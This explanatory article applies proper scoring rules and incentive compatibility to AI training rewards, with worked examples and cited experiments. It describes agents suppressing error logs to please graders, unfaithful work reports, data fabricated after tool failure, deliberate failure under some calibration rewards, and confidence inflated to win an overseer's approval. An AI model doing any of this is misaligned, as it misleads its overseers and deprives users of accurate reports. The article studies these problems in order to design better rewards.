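# Proper scoring rules and incentive compatibility as tests of whether a reward pays for deception

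## What does it mean for a reward to pay for deception?

A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring probability forecasts under which forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published an early one in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Incentive compatibility is a broader idea that economists use to study auctions, taxes and contracts. A scheme is incentive compatible if no participant can expect to gain by reporting untruthfully. Both ideas are relevant to artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems on rewards, which are a kind of incentive scheme. A reward pays for deception if a system can get more of it by misleading whoever assigns it than by reporting what the system believes.

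### A failed installation

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work through a simple case and prove formal results about it. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that runs commands and edits files on its own, has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit that lets programs use the graphics chip. The CUDA installation may fail. Error messages go to a log file by default, but the agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards them. The grader sees only the log. If the log contains an error, the grader knows that the installation failed. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may not have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and suppressed the error message. A grader who leans towards the innocent explanation gives the log with no mention of CUDA the better grade, so the agent gets a better grade for hiding errors than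 for showing them.

The agent's policy is the rule it learned in training for turning inputs (here, what it observes on the computer) into outputs (the commands it runs). The evaluator is the person, model or program whose judgement sets the reward. Grading every output by hand would take too long, so developers commonly train a reward model, which learns to predict evaluators' judgements and then scores the policy's outputs in their place. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare two attempts at a task and pick the better one. The reward model learns scores that fit their choices, and a training algorithm then gradually shifts the policy towards outputs with higher scores. Nobody in this process checks whether CUDA works, because the evaluators judge only logs, and the scores can reflect only what the evaluators saw.

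Coding agents do file misleading reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had written for developers and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. One agent pushed a fix and announced that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy status belonged to an older version that the server was still running. An evaluator who gives credit for such announcements rewards the report regardless of the state of the work. Yang and colleagues mention that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the responses of software tools, learned from training on a judge's scores to insert assurances of success into its simulated output, which raised its scores but not its accuracy.

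### Mechanisms and private information

Economists have a general theory of such situations. Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which participants send messages and a preset rule turns the messages into an outcome, such as who gets an object and who pays what. Participants know things that the mechanism's designer does not. Economists use the word "type" for everything private to a participant that affects their behaviour. A bidder's type is what the object is worth to them. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) includes an AI system's preferences, available actions and information in its type.

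Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, requiring that telling the truth be each participant's best choice whatever the others did. Later work often requires only that truth be best on average when the others are also truthful. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a mechanism that fails even this weaker requirement. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows only their own value, and all four combinations are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and recommends a sale at the midpoint between the two reported values whenever the buyer's is higher.

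If a seller to whom the object is worth nothing admits it, he sells for $10 to the low-value buyer or $50 to the high-value buyer, an average of $30. If he claims it is worth $80 to him, he loses the low-value buyer, but the high-value buyer pays $90, so he averages $45. Splitting the difference, though it seems fair, therefore pays him $15 more on average for lying. Myerson removes this incentive by changing the terms for two pairs of traders: a seller who values the object at nothing with the low-value buyer, and a seller who values it at $80 with the high-value buyer. Their sales now go through five times in six, at $20 for the first pair and $80 for the second. The seller in the example then averages $33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth, but one time in twelve the traders miss a deal that would have benefited both.

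The revelation principle implies that a scheme cannot avoid these costs by tolerating some lying. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a pattern of behaviour in which no participant gains by changing course alone. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, some incentive-compatible mechanism produces the same outcomes when participants simply report their types truthfully. In the proof, a mediator asks each participant for their type in confidence, works out the message that this type would have sent in the original mechanism, including any lies, and applies the original rule to those messages. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by sending a different message in the original mechanism, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it over the following years,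 according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize.

The revelation principle narrows a designer's search because if any scheme can achieve an outcome, a scheme with truthful reports can achieve it too. But that scheme need not reward candour. In the installation example, the agent can safely admit the failure to a mediator, because the mediator then gives the broken installation the same good grade it would have earned if the log had omitted the failure. The principle also doesn't guarantee that participants will end up in the truthful equilibrium, since the same scheme may have other, worse ones.

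Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training an AI system also differs from running an auction. A mechanism designer takes the agent's preferences as given and arranges payments so that telling the truth is in the agent's interest on that occasion. An auctioneer, for example, has to hand over the object every time. A developer uses rewards to shape the agent, and afterwards wants truthful answers from it in ordinary use, when it no longer receives rewards.

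### The misreporting gain

Incentive compatibility is a yes-or-no property, and a designer will usually want to know how far a reward falls short of it. The misreporting gain measures this:

misreporting gain = (highest expected reward of any policy) − (highest expected reward of a truthful policy)

The first term covers truthful policies too, so the misreporting gain cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when some truthful policy does as well as any other policy. A reward is approximately incentive compatible if its misreporting gain is at most a small stated amount, epsilon.

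The misreporting gain is measured against the best truthful policy. Suppose a reward gives one point for a right answer, on questions the grader can check, plus a tenth of a point for every hundred words up to 1,500. A true answer of 1,500 words earns 2.5 points, the most any policy can earn, so the misreporting gain is zero. A false answer of 1,500 words earns 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.1 points for a true answer of a hundred words, but only because it is longer. The length bonus is a flaw, and users will suffer for it, but it is the same for true and false answers.

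A zero gain doesn't guarantee that a reward favours truth. A reward that only counted words would also have a zero gain, and training on it would push the policy towards long answers, whether true or false. To favour truth, a reward has to give untruthful reports a strictly lower score than truthful ones.

### The evaluator-modelling gain

Some deception increases expected reward only if the policy has information about the evaluator. The evaluator-modelling gain is the extra expected reward a policy can get by using facts about the evaluator's errors, compared with the best policy that cannot use them. These facts, such as who is grading today or which topics this grader gets wrong, vary from case to case.

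Suppose the CUDA installation has failed. Reporting the failure earns 0.4, as partial credit for a clear account. Half the graders are trusting and give a hidden error full marks, 1. The other half rerun the installation and give a hidden error 0. A policy that cannot tell the graders apart does best by always hiding the error, for an average of 0.5. A policy that can tell them apart hides the error from the trusting graders and reports it to the careful ones, for an average of 0.7. The misreporting gain is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the evaluator-modelling gain is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Changing the details moves the two numbers independently:

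| Case | Best policy | Best truthful policy | Best policy without facts about graders' errors | Misreporting gain | Evaluator-modelling gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the graders trusting, reported failure earns 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| All graders trusting, reported failure earns 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half the graders trusting, reported failure earns 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
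| Graders misread units | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

When every grader is trusting, the same trick works on all of them, so information about individual graders adds no reward, even though lying earns more than in the other cases. Raising the credit for a reported failure to 0.6 makes truth the best choice for a policy that cannot distinguish the graders, so only a policy that can distinguish them gains from deception. The last row describes a different task, in which the agent reports how much disk space a program takes up. Half the graders mistake a figure in gigabytes for an error, and the other half do the same with gibibytes, a slightly larger unit. An answer in the unit a grader expects earns 1, the same quantity in the other unit earns 0.4, and a false figure earns 0. Knowing which unit the grader expects raises the average reward by 0.3, and a policy can get this full increase while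 reporting truthfully.

Friedl and colleagues draw a related distinction between mistakes that a policy can learn to predict and mistakes that are only noise. Suppose an evaluator marks a tenth of all yes-or-no answers wrongly. If the errors fall at random, a policy that knows the answers can earn at most 0.9 on average, which it does by giving them. If the errors all fall on one topic, a policy that answers falsely only on that topic earns 1. At the same error rate, then, only the predictable errors reward misreporting. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version for rewards based on agreement with the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, then, under mild conditions on the environment, every policy that is optimal across the training situations gives the answer the evaluator would give instead of its own best guess.

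### Truthful and correct

A report is truthful if it matches what the agent believes, and correct if it matches the world. Friedl and colleagues, who call these "honest" and "truthful" respectively, illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. If the referee follows them when they are wrong, his call is truthful but incorrect. Another referee wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes, discounts their accurate signal and disallows a valid goal. His call is also truthful, but his own poor judgement made it incorrect. A report can also be untruthful but correct, as when an agent believes an installation failed, announces success anyway, and the installation turns out to have worked.

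An evaluator can often check whether an answer is correct but can seldom check whether the speaker believes it. Rewarding correct answers may still be enough to encourage truthful ones. Suppose a referee is paid for every call that an infallible video review confirms. His best policy is to make the call he thinks is most likely to be right, so the reward favours truthful calls, including those that turn out to be wrong. The reward can stop favouring truthful calls if the review makes errors that he can predict. The word "belief" applies more loosely to an AI system than to a referee. Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a model of the world that the system uses to choose its answers, and take no position on whether it has a mind.

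The distinction limits what we can learn from counting false reports. Yang and colleagues compared claims with records, which tests whether the claims were supported but gives little evidence of what the agent believed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of agents on long programming projects, found that in 52% of failed steps the agent reported the step complete and named no failing check. Many of those reports may have been honest, because the agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and an agent that has misread a specification writes tests that confirm the misreading. Inventing data is harder to explain as an honest mistake. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose software tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. But agents that received a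 plain notice of the failure reported it honestly, which suggests that much of the fabrication came from a failure to infer what had gone wrong. All these percentages describe what agents did, so they do not measure the misreporting gain, which is a property of the reward.

### Reward as goal and as reinforcement

A reward can be understood as a goal that a model pursues or as a signal that strengthens whatever the model was doing when the reward arrived. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects for motives, describes the first case, in which a reward-seeking model favours actions it expects to lead to high reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defends the second view and proposes the name "cognition-updater" in place of "reward". Deception can arise either way. As Bergemann and colleagues note, a model may misreport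 because it understands how its reports affect its later treatment, or repeated selection may produce the same behaviour without any understanding, because misconduct that escapes detection survives training. Incentive theory applies first to which policy would earn the most reward, and whether training finds that policy is a matter for experiment. The misreporting gain is the same on both views because its definition refers only to expected reward, not to why a model acts as it does.

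## When does a score make the truth the best report?

### Scoring a probability

The misreporting gain is easiest to calculate when the report is a single number, such as a 70% chance of rain. A scoring rule sets one score for rain and another for a dry day, and both depend on the stated probability. Under a proper rule, no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, so the misreporting gain is zero. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if every false report has a lower expected score than the true belief.

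Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster states a probability q of rain and receives q dollars if it rains and 1 − q dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely and says so expects to receive 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars. Claiming to be certain of rain raises the expected payment to 0.70 dollars, so the misreporting gain is 0.12 dollars.

The Brier score repairs this by squaring the error. The forecaster scores −(1 − q)² if it rains and −q² if it doesn't. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected score is

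−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports their actual belief. The forecaster who believes 70% expects −0.21 for reporting 70%, −0.25 for reporting 50% and −0.30 for reporting 100%. A false report lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from the belief, so small exaggerations make little difference. Reporting 75% lowers it by only 0.0025.

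The logarithmic score is ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its expected value has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected score is again highest at q = p. Unlike the Brier score, it has no lower bound, and a forecaster who reports a zero chance of rain scores negative infinity if it rains. The spherical score is the probability stated for what actually happened, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). If we picture each report as an arrow with coordinates (q, 1 − q), the division gives all arrows the same length, and the expected score is highest for the arrow that points in the same direction as the belief (p, 1 − p).

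A cruder rule, the zero-one score, gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes an outcome is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 for any report above 50%, so they have no reason to lie, but they also do no better by reporting 70% than by reporting 99%.

### The curve behind every proper rule

All these rules come from one construction, a graph of the expected score against the forecaster's probability of rain, p. A report of 70% gets one fixed score if it rains and another if it doesn't, so its expected score is a straight line from the dry score at p = 0 to the rain score at p = 1. Every other report has its own line. Under a proper rule, the line for each report is the highest of all the lines at the probability reported, so the 70% line is on top at p = 0.7. A truthful forecaster's expected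 score, G(p), therefore follows the upper edge of these lines. That edge is always convex, meaning it lies on or above each of its tangents.

The construction also works in reverse. Take any convex curve G, draw its tangent at q, and use the heights of the tangent at the two ends of the graph as the payments for reporting q:

payment if it rains = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

payment if it doesn't = G(q) − qG′(q)

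Here G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. The tangent never rises above the curve, so a false report never has a higher expected score than a true one, and the gap between the tangent and the curve is the expected score lost by reporting falsely. If the curve has no straight stretches, every false report lowers the expected score and the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score comes from the bowl-shaped curve −p(1 − p), and the zero-one score from a V made of two straight lines. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, trace the first general result of this kind to McCarthy in 1956, for events with finitely many outcomes. Savage developed the theory in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version that also covers continuous quantities such as temperature.

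Convexity also gives forecasters a reason to learn more. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 50% chance expects a score of −0.25. If research would move that belief to either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, the expected score rises to −0.09. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, describes an expert who can buy simulations of the next day's weather at a fixed price, and who stops when another would add less to the expected payment than it costs. The value of one more simulation depends on how sharply the expected-score curve bends at the expert's current belief. Two strictly proper rules can therefore both produce honest forecasts that differ in precision.

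### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

Tests of language models mostly use a form of the zero-one score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave credit for right answers and nothing for wrong answers or "I don't know". Under this grading, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

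Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 30% of the questions on a test, but would guess a tenth of those correctly. If we count a guess stated as fact as an untruthful report, the misreporting gain is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 points per question. Developers compare models on differences this small. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe a real case from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

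The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for mistakes. The grader chooses a confidence threshold t, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0. School and university entrance exams have long used such penalties, among them earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues would print the threshold in each question, so that one model can guess freely when mistakes are free and hold back when they are expensive.

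The 2026 article reports a test of this on four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still had negative scores and would have done better by declining every question. The article also reports results for a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty.

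### Paying for accuracy and confidence together

A threshold reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below t. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had a model give an answer together with a number q between 0 and 1, its confidence that the answer is right. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, adds the Brier score to the usual point for a right answer:

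reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward for a wrong answer = −q²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p), which simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

Their Theorem 1 follows from this formula. Whatever answer the model gives, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. That reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

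The second part of the theorem is necessary because the model influences the event on which it is scored. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose whether it rains, a model chooses the answer that the grader will mark. Under the Brier score alone, a model asked for the capital of Australia could answer "Paris" with zero confidence and get a perfect score of 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right would score −0.25. With the point for correctness added, "Paris" still scores 0, but the honest attempt scores 0.25 on average and "Canberra" with full confidence scores 1.

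This reward is closely related to the penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Stating a confidence of 60% is like sitting many exams with different thresholds, answering in every exam whose threshold is below 60% and declining in the rest. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that, under mild conditions, adding up the scores from such exams with any non-negative weights gives a reward that never favours misstated confidence or deliberate failure. Giving the exam with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) produces exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

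### When failing on purpose pays

Replacing the Brier score with another proper rule can break the second part of the theorem. Suppose the reward is one point for a right answer plus the logarithmic score. A model that has a 50% chance of being right, and says so, expects 0.5 points for correctness and loses 0.693 on the logarithmic score, a total of −0.193. If it instead gives an answer that is surely wrong and reports zero confidence, its total is 0, so it does better by failing on purpose. The logarithmic score still makes the model report its confidence truthfully in both cases, as a proper rule should, but the model no longer gives its best answer. An honest attempt scores higher than deliberate failure only when its chance of success is above about 65%.

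When truthful confidence is the best report, greater ability never lowers the expected reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A model that has probability p of being right and reports it truthfully expects pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). If p rises slightly, the report changes too, but this has almost no effect on the expected reward because the report was already the best one available. The expected reward therefore changes at the rate f(p) − g(p). With the Brier score, this difference is 2p, which is never negative. With the logarithmic score, it is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative for any p below 27% and has no lower limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can keep it from being negative at some p. A designer can still use the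 logarithmic score by giving it less weight and not allowing confidences very close to 0 or 1.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to fail on purpose. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small open-weight model, on questions that come with several paragraphs of text. Some questions were missing the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

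| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With a doubled Brier score, a model earns more reward by failing deliberately than by trying honestly when its chance of success is below 50%. The logarithmic score raises that threshold to 65%, and it also reduced accuracy more. Both rewards caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the trained models gave up altogether, responding "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But training did not always find the policy with the highest reward. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the model trained with the logarithmic score still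 solved 27% of the hard problems, compared with 32% for the model trained on correctness alone, even though deliberate failure would have earned it more reward on most of them.

### What training on calibration rewards produced

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and how confident it was in the answer. The researchers also trained a second model on mathematics problems and, for comparison, trained other models with a reward for correctness alone.

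The calibration error is an average over ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence. Each group contributes the gap between its average confidence and its share of right answers, and larger groups get more weight. An error of 0.37 means that confidence and accuracy differed by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy: correctness reward | Accuracy: calibration reward | Calibration error: correctness reward | Calibration error: calibration reward |
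|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the models trained on correctness, because nobody asked them to state their confidence until the test. Damani and colleagues checked how much this mattered by prompting the HotpotQA model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty in the same way. Its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

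A model can also have a low calibration error when its reports are uninformative. If it stated 62% confidence for every question and got 62% of them right, its calibration error would be zero. A better test of whether confidence carries information is how often a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA this happened 69% of the time with the calibration reward and 50% of the time, no better than chance, with the correctness reward. On mathematics the figure for the calibration reward was 67%, but a separate model trained only to judge the answers reached 78%. All these measures compare the stated confidence with whether the model was right, not with what it believed.

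The results on unfamiliar questions are weaker. The error fell from 0.40 before any training to 0.21, which is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Theorem 1 gives no guarantee here, because training did not reward the model's answers to these questions.

Later experiments confirmed the gain in calibration but found some loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the mathematics training on three models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the calibration reward cut calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22, and accuracy fell by two percentage points. On the newer Qwen3-8B, the error fell from 0.32 to 0.16 and accuracy by less than one point. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the error fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, and accuracy fell by seven points. Since the reward gives no incentive to answer less accurately, the loss probably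 comes from the limits of the models or the training method. Lee and Lee recovered much of the lost accuracy by also asking the models for their confidence in their reasoning and adding penalties based on it. With these penalties, however, the confidence that maximizes expected reward is slightly below the true probability.

Rewards with the same best report can still lead to different results. Tan and colleagues designed a range of strictly proper rewards, all of which give the highest expected reward for reporting the true probability. Some penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, and others do the opposite. Models trained on the rewards that penalized overconfidence less tended to be more overconfident than models trained on the others.

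Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the calibration reward to several answers at once. In one example, a model reads a patient's symptoms and lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%, and each number receives its own Brier score. On a set of medical cases, a model trained this way scored 0.77 for covering the correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for several separate answers drawn from a model trained to give one. But the diagnosis it listed first was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

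### Outcomes that someone can check

All of these guarantees depend on a grader who can find out what happened. Damani and colleagues checked HotpotQA answers against stored answers, and kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because errors in automatic marking can make training unstable. Their reward scored the answer and the stated confidence. The model also wrote an analysis of uncertainty, but this only had to be in the right format, so the reward did not ensure that its content was truthful.

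Under a strictly proper score, the agent's best report is its own probability for whatever event the grader records. In the CUDA example, if the grader asked for the probability that the installation works and then ran a test program to find out, the agent would do best to report what it believes. If the grader instead checked the log for errors, the best report would be the agent's probability that the log looks clean, and an agent that had suppressed the error messages could truthfully put that at 100%.

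## Which flaws in a score pay for misreporting?

A strictly proper score guarantees that honest reporting maximizes the expected score, but this guarantee can fail when graders make mistakes or developers add other terms to the reward. We can add one flaw at a time to the Brier score to calculate how much each flaw rewards misreporting and whether a designer can repair it.

### Random errors in the record

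Imagine a grader who checks whether software installations worked and gets one in ten wrong, purely by chance. An agent believes that an installation has a 90% chance of working. The grader will record a success with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

because a working installation gets a correct record nine times in ten and a broken one gets a wrong record one time in ten. The expected Brier score is highest at the probability of the recorded event, so the agent does best to report 82%. Reporting its real belief of 90% would lower its expected score by the square of the difference, which makes the misreporting gain 0.08² = 0.0064.

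If the grader errs at rate e, the best report for a belief p is e + (1 − 2e)p. At an error rate of 10%, this turns 0% into 10% and 100% into 90%. Reports move towards 50%, but a higher belief still leads to a higher report, so anyone who knows the error rate can work out the belief. For example, a report of 82% implies a belief of (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 90%. The grader's records become useless only at an error rate of 50%, where the best report is 50% for every belief.

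A designer can also correct the score itself, so that the agent does best to report its belief directly. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula for this that allows different error rates for successes and failures. When the two rates are equal, it becomes

corrected score = ((1 − e) × A − e × B) / (1 − 2e),

where A is the ordinary score for the outcome that the grader recorded and B is the ordinary score for the opposite outcome. A report of 90% normally scores −0.01 for a success and −0.81 for a failure. With errors of 10%, the corrected scores are 0.09 for a recorded success and −0.91 for a recorded failure. If the installation really worked, the agent gets the first score nine times in ten and the second one time in ten, for an average of −0.01. That is exactly what a perfect grader would have given it. The same holds if the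 installation failed, so the truth is again the best report.

The correction makes scores more variable. The gap between the two possible scores for a 90% report grows from 0.8 to 1, and at an error rate of 40% it would grow to 4. A designer therefore needs more questions to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. The designer also has to know the error rate. If the true rate is 10% but the designer assumes 20%, the agent that believes 90% does best to report 100%. If the true rate is 20% and the designer assumes 10%, it does best to report 80%.

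Random errors do more harm when they are lopsided and the agent can only answer yes or no. Suppose a grader always passes a working installation but also passes 40% of broken ones. An agent that gives an installation a 30% chance of working expects the grader to record a success with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If the agent earns a point whenever its answer matches the record, its best choice is to report success, even though it thinks the installation is probably broken. Reporting success maximizes its expected score whenever it gives the installation more than about a 17% chance of working, compared with 50% under a perfect grader.

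### Errors that a policy can predict

Liu and Chen's correction assumes the error rate is the same for every question. Suppose the grader still gets a tenth of the records wrong, but all the errors fall on one topic, where it gets every record backwards. An agent that believes 90% on every question, and can recognize the topic, does best to report 10% there and 90% elsewhere. Its misreporting gain is 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, ten times as much as when the same number of errors fell at random. Applying the correction for a 10% error rate makes the problem worse, because the best report falls to 0% on the bad topic and rises to 100% on all others.

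The evaluator-modelling gain isolates the part of this reward that comes from information about the grader. Let π be the probability that the grader will record a success. It varies with features such as the topic or the grader's identity, and its average is m. A policy that cannot use these features does best to report m every time, and expects a Brier score of −m(1 − m), or m² − m. A policy that can use them reports π in each case and expects the average of π² − π, which equals the average of π² minus m. Subtracting the first score from the second gives

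evaluator-modelling gain = (average of π²) − m² = variance of π.

A variance is zero only if the quantity never changes, so the gain disappears only when the features carry no information about the label beyond what the policy can already infer from the question. When beliefs differ between questions, the same calculation applies to each one, and the overall gain is the average of the results.

In the example, π is 0.9 for nine questions in ten and 0.1 for the tenth. Its average is 0.82 and its variance is 0.0576. The remaining 0.0064 of the misreporting gain is the same amount that random errors produced. This split holds generally under the Brier score if the features reveal nothing about the truth:

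misreporting gain = (m − p)² + variance of π.

An agent that reports a single probability can gain from a grader's predictable errors only by misreporting. The agent that reports disk space can gain from them truthfully, by using whichever unit the grader expects.

The Brier score rewards knowledge of the grader as much as knowledge of the world if both improve predictions of the label equally. If research moves a forecaster's belief from 50% to either 10% or 90%, the expected score improves by 0.16, which is the variance of the updated belief. Other strictly proper scores give different amounts, but they also reward information that helps predict the label.

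A designer can sometimes hide from the policy the features that errors depend on. If errors depend on who is grading, the designer can assign graders at random after the policy has answered, which removes the gain from recognizing them. Liu and Chen's formula can then correct the average error that remains. But the designer cannot hide the topic, because the policy has to read the question, so errors that depend on the topic require a better grader. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes covers the corresponding case for plain answers.

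### Bonuses that depend on the report

Perfect records are not enough if the reward also depends directly on how confident the agent sounds. An evaluator who prefers assured answers introduces such a term. Suppose the reward gives the Brier score a weight w_C and adds a bonus of w_A times the stated confidence q. Apart from a part that the report cannot change, the expected reward is

−w_C(q − p)² + w_A q.

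Its slope is −2w_C(q − p) + w_A, which is zero at

q = p + w_A/(2w_C).

With w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.1, the agent does best to add five percentage points to every belief, up to a maximum of 100%. The misreporting gain is w_A²/(4w_C), or 0.0025. Even a tiny bonus leads to some exaggeration because the expected Brier score is flat at the true belief, so a small exaggeration barely worsens the score but increases the bonus in proportion to its size.

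In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that any strictly proper score stops being strictly proper when you add a smooth, non-constant bonus that depends only on the report. The agent exaggerates less where the expected-score curve bends more sharply at its belief. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, but the logarithmic curve bends more sharply near 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, the same bonus therefore raises the report by about 2.5 percentage points when the belief is 50%, but by only half a point when it is 95%.

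### A confidence threshold for acting alone

The main case in Lovén and colleagues' paper is an agent that states its confidence before it acts. An overseer approves the action only if the stated confidence reaches a threshold t, and the agent earns a bonus for approved work. If the agent's belief p is below t, raising the report to t lowers its expected score by w_C(t − p)². The agent gains by exaggerating whenever the bonus is larger than that loss.

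With w_C = 1 and a bonus of 0.04, exaggerating raises the agent's expected reward whenever its belief is within 20 points of the threshold. The table shows the agent's best reports when the overseer wants to approve only work with at least a 70% chance of success.

| Agent's belief | Best report, threshold 70% | Approved? | Best report, threshold 90% | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | No | 40% | No |
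| 55% | 70% | Yes | 55% | No |
| 65% | 70% | Yes | 65% | No |
| 75% | 75% | Yes | 90% | Yes |
| 95% | 95% | Yes | 95% | Yes |

The obvious threshold of 70% lets through work with only a 55% chance of success. The overseer also can't undo the exaggeration by calculation, as with random errors, because a report of 70% may come from any belief between 50% and 70%. A threshold of 90% leads to the right decision in every row. Lovén and colleagues show that an overseer who knows the size of the bonus should raise the threshold above the desired standard by the square root of bonus/w_C, here 20 points. They also prove that this does better than any rule in which the chance of approval rises linearly with the report. But the threshold can't go above 100%, and with a bonus of 0.16, an agent that believes the chance of success is 60% would report 100% if approval required it. A single threshold can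 also fail when the bonus differs from task to task.

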